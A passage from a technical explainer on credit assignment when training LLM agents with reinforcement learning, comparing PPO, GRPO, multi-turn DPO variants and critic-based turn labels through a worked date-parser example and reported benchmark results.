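| 5. Updates the changelog | 0.10 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| 6. Submits | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With $\lambda = 0$, turn 3 gets most of the blame, and turn 2, which uncovered the error, gets credit. With $\lambda = 1$, each advantage is the final reward minus the value before the turn, so every turn gets blamed. Even with $\lambda = 0.9$, the useful turn 2 gets an advantage of −0.28, because most of turn 3's negative advantage is added to it.

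The right-hand column is correct on average, even though it looks like the worst of the three. If 45% of attempts succeed after turn 2, that turn gets $1 - 0.35 = +0.65$ in those attempts and −0.35 in the other 55%. The average is +0.10, the same value $\lambda = 0$ gave from a single attempt. With $\lambda = 1$, it takes many attempts for the noise to average out.

The good result with $\lambda = 0$ depends on the value model detecting the missing check from the code alone, which is difficult. Its estimate falls from 0.45 to 0.15 after turn 3, before any test has exposed the mistake. Suppose instead that it misses the bug and raises its estimate after the passing test in turn 4, so that the values before turns 4, 5 and 6 are 0.55, 0.70 and 0.70. With $\lambda = 0$, the faulty edit now gets an advantage of +0.10 and the submission gets −0.70, so training would reinforce the bug and discourage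 the agent from submitting its work. With $\lambda = 1$, turn 3 still gets −0.45, because later predictions don't enter its advantage.

PPO's credit assignment depends on the accuracy of its value model, and a smaller $\lambda$ increases that dependence. Errors in the value model can bias the advantage estimates. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues considered bias worse than noise because more samples reduce noise, but a biased estimate can lead to a poor policy however much data there is. They also noted that setting $\lambda$ below 1 introduces bias only if the value model is inaccurate, whereas setting $\gamma$ below 1 does so even with a perfect one.

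Turn-level rewards fit into the same formula. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) adds each one to $\delta_t$ at the last token of its turn. If a check on the code after turn 3 gave a reward of −0.2, and the values in the table stayed the same, the $\lambda = 0$ advantage for that turn would fall from −0.30 to −0.50.

### Tokens or turns as actions

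The table treats a whole turn as one action. Most PPO code for language models instead treats each token as an action, a convention carried over from single-answer training. This choice affects both the probability ratio and the discounting.

When each token is an action, each has its own ratio, and clipping removes tokens from the update one at a time. When a whole turn is the action, its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes compound. If each of 100 tokens becomes 1% more likely, each token's ratio is only 1.01, but the turn's ratio is $1.01^{100} \approx 2.7$, which is above the limit of 1.2. If the turn's advantage is positive, clipping then removes the entire turn from the update.

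One way around this is to take the geometric mean of the token ratios, which in this example is 1.01. This puts long and short turns on the same scale, but it can hide a large change in a single token. If one token out of 100 becomes 50% more likely and the rest don't change, the geometric mean is only 1.004.

Discounting is much more sensitive to whether each step is a turn or a token. With a discount of 0.99 per turn, the first of 64 turns still gets about 53% of the final reward. With a discount of 0.999 per token, a token written 10,000 tokens before the end gets about 0.005% of it. Li, Zhou and colleagues report that token-level PPO needs both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ fixed at 1.0, because even a tiny reduction leaves early tokens with almost none of the reward and training diverges. At the turn level, 0.99 and 0.9 worked well.

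With both parameters at 1, the advantages in token-level PPO follow the pattern in the right-hand column of the table. In a failed attempt, every token gets a negative advantage as long as the value model predicts any chance of success at that token. The size of the advantage varies from token to token, unlike in GRPO, but PPO mostly loses the main benefit of a value model, which is identifying the bad turn from a single attempt.

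### ArCHer and Turn-PPO

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) was an early method that combined a turn-level value model with a token-level policy. The value model estimates the future reward from a given history, and the future reward if the agent gives a particular reply. The difference is the reply's advantage. A separate policy-gradient step then trains the policy token by token, using that advantage as the reward at the end of the turn. This step closely resembles RLHF on a single answer, except that the estimated advantage replaces the reward model's score.

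Zhou and colleagues used GPT-2, a model with about 100 million parameters, on text games and WebShop. In Twenty Questions, the agent has to guess a word from a list of 157 and loses a point for every question that doesn't end the game. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average score just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. On the four harder tasks, ArCHer also beat a baseline that imitated the best 10% of recent attempts and another that used a value model to choose among five replies from a frozen policy. On WebShop, the trained GPT-2 outperformed GPT-3.5 with carefully written prompts.

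Turn-level values explain only part of the hundredfold gain. ArCHer's value model also learns from a store of past attempts, whereas PPO discards each batch after using it. When Zhou and colleagues limited the store to the latest 48 rollouts, training became unstable. Their theoretical argument for turn-level values is that, in the worst case, a token-level value model's error is larger by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a turn. For $L = 64$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the factor is 7.6. The models tested were tiny by today's standards, and the only larger one, with 7 billion parameters, played an easier version of Twenty Questions.

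Turn-PPO keeps ordinary PPO but makes the turn the action throughout. Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that a token-level value model has an unnecessarily hard job. Within a reply, each step adds one token to the history, but between replies a whole page of tool output may arrive at once. Turn-PPO reads the value only once per turn, after the environment's output and before the agent's reply, and gives the whole reply one advantage. The cost in computation is the same. They compared it with GRPO and token-level PPO on WebShop and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can make irreversible mistakes. The numbers are average rewards:

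| Task | Model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning off | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning on | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Turn-PPO's gains over token-level PPO on WebShop are at most 0.03, which is hard to interpret without error bars. Its gains on Sokoban are larger, but it isn't clear that better value estimates explain them, because Turn-PPO also clips whole turns, and it clips far more often than token-level PPO. Li, Zhou and colleagues think the frequent clipping makes training smoother by excluding turns on which the policy has already shifted a lot.

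### Stale rollouts

Clipping works best when the current policy is close to the one that generated the data, and each update on a batch moves the two apart. If a trainer collects 512 trajectories and updates on 128 at a time, the first update uses fresh data and the next three use data from an increasingly outdated policy.

Long agent tasks add another delay in systems that update the model while other attempts are still running, because a long attempt may end many updates after it began. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the agent wrote it and has 0.13 by the time the trainer receives the attempt, so the ratio is already 1.3. If the token's advantage is positive, clipping removes its gradient before the token has contributed to any update.

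Cursor's main strategy for Composer 2 is to keep the data as fresh as possible. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the machines that generate rollouts receive new weights quickly and can switch to them mid-rollout, so later tokens come from newer weights than earlier ones. Composer 2 uses only some of its parameters for each token. During training, the system reuses the parameters selected when the token was generated, because a different selection would change the token's probability even with the same weights.

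In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling*, Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the data becomes stale. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with token-level PPO to answer questions using a search tool. Around steps 250 to 300 of one failed run, the advantages became highly variable and the share of valid tool calls collapsed. The gradient then exploded and the success rate fell. Most of the clipped tokens were formatting symbols, such as the angle brackets around a search query, which carry little meaning but are required for a search to work.

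The SORL method uses the geometric-mean ratio for each turn, which gives all tokens in a turn the same push, based on their average advantage. This shrank the gradient by several orders of magnitude, but performance still occasionally dropped sharply. SORL therefore also measures the size of the part of the gradient that clipping removed, and divides the update by that size whenever it is greater than 1. As a result, batches with a lot of clipping, a sign of stale data, cause smaller updates.

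On two question-answering datasets, PPO improved quickly and later collapsed, while the PPO version of SORL remained stable. SORL also remained stable with four updates per batch. Ordinary gradient clipping, which caps the size of every update, only delayed PPO's collapse. On medical questions, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SORL reached an average accuracy of 53.9%, compared with 46.1% for the best checkpoint of a PPO-trained search agent. That baseline is not strong, since the same model scored 48.0% without training when prompted to reason step by step.

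The search agents had at most three turns, although the paper's title includes "long-horizon". Li, Elmahdy and colleagues also tested SORL in a system that generates and trains simultaneously, where it did better than PPO, but the task was mathematics rather than tool use. It is still unclear how well SORL would work on a coding attempt with hundreds of stale turns.

### Choosing between PPO and GRPO

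Many agent developers avoid the value model and use GRPO or a close relative. Most obviously, this saves memory, about 50% according to *RC-GRPO* (2026), because PPO has to hold a second network alongside the policy. According to *TSR* (2026), learning the value model can be unstable and take a lot of compute. The value model also needs its own tuning. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that its learning rate had to be 5 to 10 times the policy's, and that slight changes to either rate could make training fail.

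GRPO needs several attempts at each task, so 32 rollouts cover only two tasks in groups of 16, whereas PPO can attempt 32 different tasks once each. Unlike GRPO, PPO can learn from a task on which every attempt fails, provided its value model, trained on other tasks, predicted some chance of success.

Another drawback is that GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. In Composer 2, which uses groups of attempts and no value model, the model summarises its work on long tasks and continues from the summary. The final reward applies to every token in the chain, including the summaries. A summary that drops an important detail becomes less likely only because attempts containing such summaries fail more often. Some methods try to assign credit more precisely by giving turns their own credit, still without a value model.

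Direct comparisons of PPO and GRPO on agent tasks disagree. In the Turn-PPO experiments, GRPO crashed in three of five settings. Li, Zhou and colleagues tried to stop the crash on WebShop by no longer dividing by the standard deviation, removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and using more tasks with fewer attempts each. Only the last change helped, and it delayed the crash but didn't prevent it. In the two settings where GRPO did not crash, it matched token-level PPO.

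Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization*, report the opposite ranking. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GRPO completed 75.3% of tasks in AlfWorld, the household simulation, and PPO completed 54.4%. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the results were much closer, at 82.0% for GRPO and 80.4% for PPO. On WebShop, GRPO's success rate was four to five percentage points higher. However, Han and colleagues ran GRPO themselves and did not rerun PPO, so part of the difference may come from the training setup. In the medical experiments with SORL, where one team trained both, the GRPO version scored 55.3% and the PPO version 53.9%.

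All the comparisons use models with at most 8 billion parameters and attempts of at most 50 steps. I would interpret the results differently if they came from large models on long tasks.

Composer 2 is far larger and makes hundreds of tool calls, which shows that training on groups of attempts can succeed at that scale. However, Cursor does not report a matching PPO run.

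## How does DPO learn from pairs of trajectories?

DPO can learn from stored pairs of attempts at the same task, as long as the better attempt in each pair is labeled, whereas PPO and GRPO need fresh rollouts from the current policy.

### From a penalised reward to a loss

DPO starts from the RLHF objective, the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from a reference model. For one prompt $x$, some algebra turns that objective into

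$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*),$$

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ is a normalising term that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to one. It doesn't depend on the policy $\pi$, so the optimal policy is $\pi^*$, which makes the last divergence zero. This assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over answers.

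Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it sums over every possible answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got rid of it by solving for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels. With the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, the loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is

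$$L = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. Each update raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, both with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is close to 1 when the policy has the pair in the wrong order and close to 0 when it strongly favours the right answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

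Pairs labelled by tests don't fit the Bradley–Terry assumption well. The formula gives the worse attempt some chance of being preferred, however large the difference in reward. In test-labelled pairs, the better attempt is always preferred, so widening the reward margin always lowers the loss, and training has no natural stopping point.

### The two date-parser attempts

A trajectory's log-probability is a sum over the agent's turns. The environment's replies have the same probability under both models, so they cancel in each ratio.

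The successful and failed attempts at the date parser are identical until turn 3. The log-ratios for turns 1 and 2 appear in both sums and cancel, so DPO directly trains only what the agent wrote from turn 3 onwards. Suppose partway through training, the remaining log-ratios add up to +2 for the successful attempt and −3 for the failed one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. The loss is about 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start of training, and the factor $\sigma(-m)$ is about 0.38, down from 0.5.

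DPO makes the faulty edit in turn 3 less likely, but it does the same to the harmless test run and changelog entry that followed. If the successful attempt contains the same two steps, DPO also raises their probability there. The two effects don't cancel exactly, because in the successful attempt the steps follow a different edit.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so values of −1 for the successful attempt and −6 for the failed one would give the same margin of 0.5, even though the successful attempt would have become less likely. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues explain in *From r to Q* (2024) why this is normal when the reference model has already learned to imitate the preferred answers. The average log-ratio over the reference model's outputs equals minus the KL divergence between the two models, so it must be negative once the policy has changed. This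 is a risk for an agent because the lost probability can go to actions in neither attempt, such as malformed tool calls.

### Why the normalising terms may not cancel

In an agent task, the single-answer formula gives a different normalising term at each turn, because $Z$ depends on the history. In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) point out that these terms don't cancel in general. After turn 3, the two date-parser attempts have different histories and so different values of $Z$.

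Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that the cancellation still works under a further assumption. Let $V(h_t)$ be the future reward, minus the divergence penalty, that the best policy expects from history $h_t$. The best policy then satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)} = r_t + \mathbb{E}[V(h_{t+1})] - V(h_t).$$

The derivation is for single tokens, where the next history is the old text plus the new token. The next history is therefore certain, and the expectation is $V(h_{t+1})$. When the equation is summed over a complete attempt, the intermediate values cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the total reward minus $V(h_1)$, and $V(h_1)$ cancels between the two attempts if both started from the same task.

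A tool's reply can break this assumption. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) notes that a multi-turn DPO loss of this kind is valid only if the history fully determines each tool reply. Running code usually meets that condition, but a live search engine may not. Suppose the same query returns a useful page half the time, with $V = 0.8$ after a useful page and 0.2 otherwise. Two attempts with the same query can then differ in $V$ by 0.6 through luck alone, and DPO attributes that difference to what the agent wrote.

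Shi and colleagues' method, DMPO, changes the penalty to the divergence between the policy's and the reference model's distributions over state-action pairs. Each distribution gives the share of the agent's steps spent on each pair, with later steps discounted by a factor $\gamma$. The optimum then has a single constant $Z$ for all states.

Attempts of different lengths still contain different multiples of $\beta \log Z$. DMPO therefore divides each attempt's discounted reward by the sum of its discount weights, which leaves exactly one copy on each side. This assumes that preferences depend on a weighted average of the rewards in an attempt, whereas the standard model uses their total. The resulting loss is trajectory-level DPO with each turn's log-ratio multiplied by

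$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T},$$

where $T$ is the number of turns and $t$ counts from 0. For six turns and $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights are 1, 0.79, 0.59, 0.42, 0.27 and 0.13. The faulty edit in turn 3 gets 0.59 and the submission 0.13. This suits tasks that an agent usually ruins early, but a bug introduced in the last edit of a long attempt would hardly count.

DMPO is also an approximation. An agent's history contains everything that has happened, which limits the shares that any policy can produce. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum in their derivation may therefore be unattainable.

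The DMPO experiments used 7-billion-parameter models in simulated environments. When the rejected attempts contained repeated actions or meaningless text, DMPO scored 0.666 on WebShop, compared with 0.641 for DPO, both with Llama 2. DPO did better on the AlfWorld household tasks similar to those in training, scoring 0.474 to DMPO's 0.433. With cleaner pairs, the two methods scored almost the same on WebShop. DMPO's clearest advantage was on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, where DPO's performance fell quickly as the rejected attempts got longer and DMPO's did not.

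### Early differences and unequal lengths

If the successful attempt had begun by running the tests and the failed one by reading the issue, no turns would cancel in the DPO loss. DPO would then lower the probability of every turn in the failed attempt, even the sensible first step of reading the issue. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) make this objection to trajectory-level DPO in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*. GRPO has the same weakness in this case because it assigns the same advantage to every turn in an attempt.

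Length causes a separate problem when DPO sums log-ratios over tokens. If a failed attempt has 50,000 agent-written tokens, lowering each token's probability by 0.1% changes the summed log-ratio by about −50. With $\beta = 0.1$, that adds 5 to the margin and reduces $\sigma(-m)$ to less than 0.01. The pair then has almost no further effect on training, although the agent is nearly as likely as before to write the faulty edit.

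*When and What to Teach* (2026) trains web agents on trimmed pairs of trajectories and scores each trajectory by its average log-probability per turn. Averaging stops long trajectories from dominating, but a decisive turn in a 50-turn trajectory then counts for only a fiftieth of the score.

Truong and colleagues instead match similar moments in the two attempts by action, tool and overlap in the agent's memory. Each matched pair gets its own margin, so training can stop on one decision while continuing on another. But the two histories in a matched pair are similar, not identical, so the single-prompt derivation doesn't strictly apply.

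In *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) compared phone-assistant attempts that both finished the task but followed different privacy preferences. A cautious user might refuse a permission or log out at the end, which adds steps. To line up attempts of different lengths, they inserted "no action" placeholders, but a plain step-by-step DPO loss trained on the placeholders too. Their method, TIPO, ignores positions where the preferred attempt has a placeholder and gives more weight to steps that matter for privacy. Its compliance score was 46.2, compared with 31.9 for DPO. The dataset has only 151 tasks, and the weights come from rules about which actions protect privacy. Such rules would be much harder to write for software bugs.

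### Does DPO assign credit by itself?

*From r to Q* also suggests a more optimistic view of DPO, because the log-ratio for an action in the equation above equals the action's advantage under the best policy. A model trained with DPO on whole answers therefore contains an implicit estimate of how much each token helped. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that, in the token-by-token setting, this log-ratio form can represent any reward function, up to changes that don't affect the preferences.

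"From r to Q*: Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function" gives an example as evidence that training finds useful estimates for individual words. A 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and a correct summary of a job negotiation was then altered to give the wrong salary and job level. The model's log-ratios were low on the altered words and changed little elsewhere, although the training labels had covered only whole summaries.

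Something similar could happen with agents. Harmless changelog entries would appear in both preferred and rejected attempts, so over many pairs the increases and decreases in their probability would roughly cancel, while faulty edits would appear mostly in rejected attempts. The theorem doesn't guarantee this. If every failed attempt also updates the changelog and no successful one does, the labels can't distinguish the effect of the faulty edits from that of the changelog updates. The proof also doesn't cover random tool replies.

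The same theory implies that searching for more probable outputs should find better ones. When Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues kept five candidate continuations at each step of writing a summary, the summaries' win rate rose by 10–15%, but it then fell when they kept more. In *Agent Q*, Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of search within each action of a web agent and got only a marginal gain.

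### Where the pairs come from

An early method, ETO, paired a model's failures with expert successes. In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) first trained Llama 2 to imitate expert trajectories. The model then attempted each training task once, and DPO trained it to prefer the expert's trajectory wherever its own had received a lower reward. ETO raised the average score on WebShop from 63.1 to 67.4 and on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks from 53.0 to 65.0.

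ETO treats the agent's actions as wrong from the first turn, which Song, Yin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They also tried comparing single actions after the same expert history, but the WebShop score fell to 8.3, and gentler settings raised it only to 62.8. They suspected that an attempt's final reward didn't measure the quality of a single action accurately enough. ETO also depended on the initial imitation. Without it, ETO lowered the untrained model's score from 17.9 to 12.5.

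Agent Q gets better estimates for single actions by searching a tree of possible attempts. On each web page, the model proposes several actions and ranks them by how useful they seem. The search tries different branches and records how often each action leads to success. Each action's score combines that success rate with the model's ranking. Two actions on the same page form a pair if their scores differ enough. Putta and colleagues prove that DPO on such pairs would find the best policy if the scores reflected that policy's true values, but in practice the scores are estimates from a limited search.

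On WebShop, Agent Q beat DPO applied to whole attempts by only 0.9 percentage points. The difference was larger on OpenTable, a live restaurant-booking site where tasks took about 14 steps, twice as many as on WebShop. Llama 3 70B completed 18.6% of bookings before training and 67.2% after imitating 600 successful attempts. DPO on whole attempts raised this to 71.8%, and Agent Q to 81.7%. However, Agent Q's search has to return to earlier pages to try other actions, which isn't always possible on a real website.

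*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) avoids the search by assuming that the expert was right. At each step of an expert trajectory, the current agent proposes four actions. The training code discards any that it can't parse or that match the expert's action, and takes the most probable of the rest as the rejected action, without executing it. Both actions in the pair follow the same history, so the normalising term cancels even if the environment is random.

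An imitation loss keeps the expert's action from losing probability. Chen and Yuille also rewrite the same decision in several tool-call formats, so that the model doesn't learn to prefer one format. Their results for Qwen3.5-9B, in percent, cover general tool use (StableToolBench), simulated retail customer service (τ-bench) and actions on web pages (Mind2Web):

| Training method | StableToolBench | τ-bench retail | Mind2Web |
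|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 78.5 | 21.7 | 45.6 |
| Imitation with varied formats | 92.2 | 23.8 | 52.4 |
| ETO | 92.5 | 20.9 | 56.8 |
| GRPO | 88.6 | 40.0 | not run |
| Agentic-DPO | 94.1 | 41.4 | 64.4 |

Varied formats accounted for most of the improvement on StableToolBench but contributed little on τ-bench, where the improvement came mainly from the comparison with the agent's own mistakes. With a 2-billion-parameter model, removing the imitation loss during DPO lowered the StableToolBench score from 90.9% to 72.5%. Skipping the initial imitation training lowered the score to zero, because the model stopped producing valid tool calls.

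Agentic-DPO can also penalize good actions. If the expert runs the tests before opening the parser and the agent opens the parser first, the agent's action can become the rejected one even though it may be equally sensible.

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses an evaluator to make this judgement. The agent writes a Python function of up to 50 lines with a simulated human collaborator, who knows details that the instructions leave out. The agent has at most ten rounds to ask questions and submit code, and succeeds only if the code passes ten hidden tests.

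The evaluator is a language model that sees the reference solution, which the agent cannot see. It learns from pairs of successful and failed attempts, and scores each turn by the turn's average log-ratio per token. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues sample 16 replies at each turn and have the evaluator rank them. They then use DPO to train the agent to prefer a random reply from the top half over a random one from the bottom half. This stage requires no further conversations with the collaborator.

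With Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate rose from 22.4% to 40.4%, the same as GPT-4o's, while DPO on whole attempts reached 34.4%. When the evaluator didn't have the reference solution, the agent it produced succeeded only 31.2% of the time. When the evaluator didn't average over tokens, the agent's replies became shorter and shorter, and its success rate fell to 3.6%. With 3,000 training attempts, DPO on whole attempts was still ahead, because the evaluator needs more data.

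### Stored pairs or fresh rollouts

Offline DPO saves the most time when interaction is slow. On τ-bench, Chen and Yuille report that a gradient step takes 1.6 times as long with Agentic-DPO as with plain imitation, and 13.6 times as long with GRPO, which has to generate new conversations. These figures exclude the time needed to collect the expert trajectories.

Stored attempts can come from a weaker model. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on attempts by the 8B model. Imitating the successful attempts lowered the 70B model's success rate from 35.0% to 31.9%, whereas DPO on whole attempts raised it to 41.8% and SWEET-RL to 45.6%. When the agent always fails a task, GRPO gets no learning signal from its attempts, but ETO can pair each failure with an expert's successful trajectory.

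The evidence on stability is mixed. In the ETO experiments, PPO scored 29.1 on unfamiliar AlfWorld tasks, far below the 67.2 of the imitation-trained model it started from, while ETO scored 72.4. But ETO's τ-bench result in the table above has a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three runs, compared with 2.5 for GRPO and 3.5 for Agentic-DPO. Training on pairs of single actions seems to make DPO more stable in this setting. GRPO and Agentic-DPO have τ-bench scores too close to rank, and GRPO might have done better with groups larger than four.

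A fixed set of pairs also becomes less useful as the policy changes. Once the agent stops making the faulty edit, it learns little more from that pair, and a new mistake in handling two-digit years won't appear in any stored pair. Song, Yin and colleagues had the agent generate new failures in each round but kept the same tasks and expert trajectories. Scores on WebShop and ScienceWorld improved for two rounds and then declined. On AlfWorld, the agent performed worse after the second round than after imitation alone.

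Some methods create new pairs during training. Agentic-DPO periodically samples new mistakes from the current agent. The 9-billion-parameter model performed best after one round of this, while the 2-billion-parameter model improved for several rounds before it began to overfit. Truong and colleagues generate a few complete attempts per task with the current policy and pair the best with the worst, with small penalties for tool calls and length. They present DPO as an alternative to GRPO that uses less compute, but their method still generates new rollouts, so any saving depends on needing fewer of them.

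Agentic-DPO trains only on histories from expert trajectories, even when the mistakes are fresh. An agent that makes a mistake in use may therefore reach a situation the expert never faced. Chen and Yuille give the agent some practice at recovering from errors by inserting an error and its correction into the expert's history, but the agent still doesn't experience the consequences of its own mistakes.

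## How does a written critique become a score?

PPO and GRPO need numeric rewards and DPO needs preference pairs, but a critique is text. The usual solution is to ask the critic for verdicts in a fixed format alongside its comments. A short program then extracts the verdicts and passes them to the trainer.

The critic's input contains the task, the trajectory and often privileged information such as the reference solution. The critic comments on each turn and ends each comment with a label. For the failed date-parser attempt, with 1 for a sound turn, −1 for a major error and 0 for anything in between, it might write:

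| Turn | Comment | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the issue | Finds out what the user reported. | 1 |
| 2. Runs the tests, gets an error | Reproduces the bug. | 1 |
| 3. Makes the faulty edit | This edit drops the case of an empty string. | −1 |
| 4. Runs one test, which passes | The test doesn't cover empty input. | 0 |
| 5. Updates the changelog | Accurate and harmless. | 1 |
| 6. Submits | Submits without noticing the fault in turn 3. | 0 |

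The trainer can use each label as a turn-level reward, or rank whole attempts by the sum of their labels. It can also rank candidate replies at a single turn and train on the better and worse ones with DPO, as SWEET-RL does. If the critic quotes the faulty words in a turn, the trainer can penalise only those tokens. Since the trainer discards the comments, having the critic write them helps only if it makes the labels more accurate.

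### Labels for turns and steps

*Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains Qwen3-8B to handle retail customer service. Its method, TARL, uses GPT-4.1 as the critic. GPT-4.1 receives the whole conversation and the correct tool calls, and labels each turn −1, 0 or 1. At most one turn per conversation can get −1.

Success at the task adds 10 points and a major error subtracts 5. The sound turns together add at most 5 points, however long the conversation is. In the failed date-parser attempt, the three sound turns add 2.5 and the faulty edit subtracts 5, for a total of −2.5. A flawless successful attempt gets 15. An attempt that goes wrong in turn 1 and never recovers gets −5. Because failed attempts can get different scores, GRPO can learn something even from a group in which every attempt fails.

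The version of TARL that worked best still gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, based on the total. Tan and colleagues also tried placing each score at the end of its own turn and training with PPO, but training became unstable and the reward fell below that of ordinary PPO. They suspect that placing scores this way relies too much on the critic's accuracy and gives too little blame to turns after a major error. Using the total makes a wrong label less harmful, but the update no longer singles out turn 3.

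On the retail tasks of τ-bench, the success rate was 42.6% before training, 51.3% with GRPO and 53.9% with TARL. It reached 57.4% when Tan and colleagues added mathematics problems to the TARL training to keep the model exploring. The mathematics problems made little difference without the critic, and the critic alone added only 2.6 points over GRPO.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, put the penalty on the faulty steps themselves, though in single answers to mathematics problems. A general-purpose model with 70 or 72 billion parameters reads each solution and lists the wrong steps. It does this four times, and a vote decides which steps count as wrong. The reward for token $t$ is

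$$R_t = 2r - p_t,$$

where $r$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and $p_t$ is 1 if the token belongs to a wrong step. A token in a correct solution therefore gets 2 or 1, and a token in an incorrect one gets 0 or −1. GRPO then compares each token's reward with the average over all tokens in the group.

Suppose one of four equally long date-parser attempts succeeds, and each failed attempt has one faulty turn containing a sixth of its tokens. The average reward is 0.375. Before division by the standard deviation, the faulty turns get −1.375 and the other turns in the failed attempts get −0.375. Without the critic, every turn in the failed attempts would get −0.5. The method penalizes the bad edit most, but it still discourages the useful test run in turn 2.

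With Qwen2.5-7B, CAPO averaged 34.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. A single critique without a vote reached 34.4%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, raising the penalty for a wrong step from 1 to 5 lowered the average from 25.9% to 23.2%. When the penalty was too heavy, the model wrote long solutions full of simple, correct steps and got fewer final answers right. An agent might similarly learn to pad its attempts with harmless turns, such as rereading files.

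### Showing the critic the answer

In *CriticSearch*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained agents to answer questions that require facts from several documents. After each attempt, a frozen critic reads the trajectory and the correct answer, and marks each search as good or bad. This is easier than judging a search in advance, because the trajectory shows whether the search led towards the answer.

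The good turns in an attempt share one point equally, and the bad ones get nothing. The trainer adds a quarter of this score to three quarters of the GRPO advantage. In the failed date-parser attempt, the GRPO advantage was −0.58. With three good turns, each gets $0.25 \times \tfrac{1}{3} - 0.75 \times 0.58 \approx -0.35$, and the bad turns get −0.43, so the test run scores only slightly higher than the faulty edit. The critic matters more when every attempt in a group fails, because the GRPO part is then zero and only the good turns get a positive score.

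Qwen2.5-7B averaged 35.3% over four question sets with the outcome reward alone, 36.6% with a critic that didn't see the answer, and 38.4% with a critic that did. Most of the gain from showing the critic the answer came from Bamboogle, where the score rose from 41.6% to 47.2%. The score on HotpotQA fell slightly.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues got mixed results for this model when they replaced the 7-billion-parameter critic with a 30-billion-parameter one. Three scores improved, but the Bamboogle score fell to 40.8%, which brought the average down to 37.7%. They still conclude that larger critics train better agents. The agents made at most four searches, so the method has not been tested on long attempts.

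### Scoring particular words

In *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the critic ties parts of its critique to exact phrases in the output. To create training examples, GPT-4o reasons about an answer, writes a critique, and then copies out the answer's good and poor phrases, based on the critique. Llama 3.1 8B learns from these examples to produce both the critique and the lists of phrases.

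When the policy writes a new answer, this trained critic reviews it. A program finds the phrases quoted in the critique and gives each of their tokens a reward of 1 or −1, and all other tokens get 0. PPO then computes advantages from these rewards using generalized advantage estimation. With $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$, a token 20 places before a penalty receives about a third of it, before the value model's corrections.

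For turn 3, the critic could quote the expression that takes the first character of the text. But the real fault is a missing check, and missing code has no tokens to penalise. In a similar example from Wang and colleagues, a function failed to try both ways of joining two strings, and the critic penalised a nearby loop.

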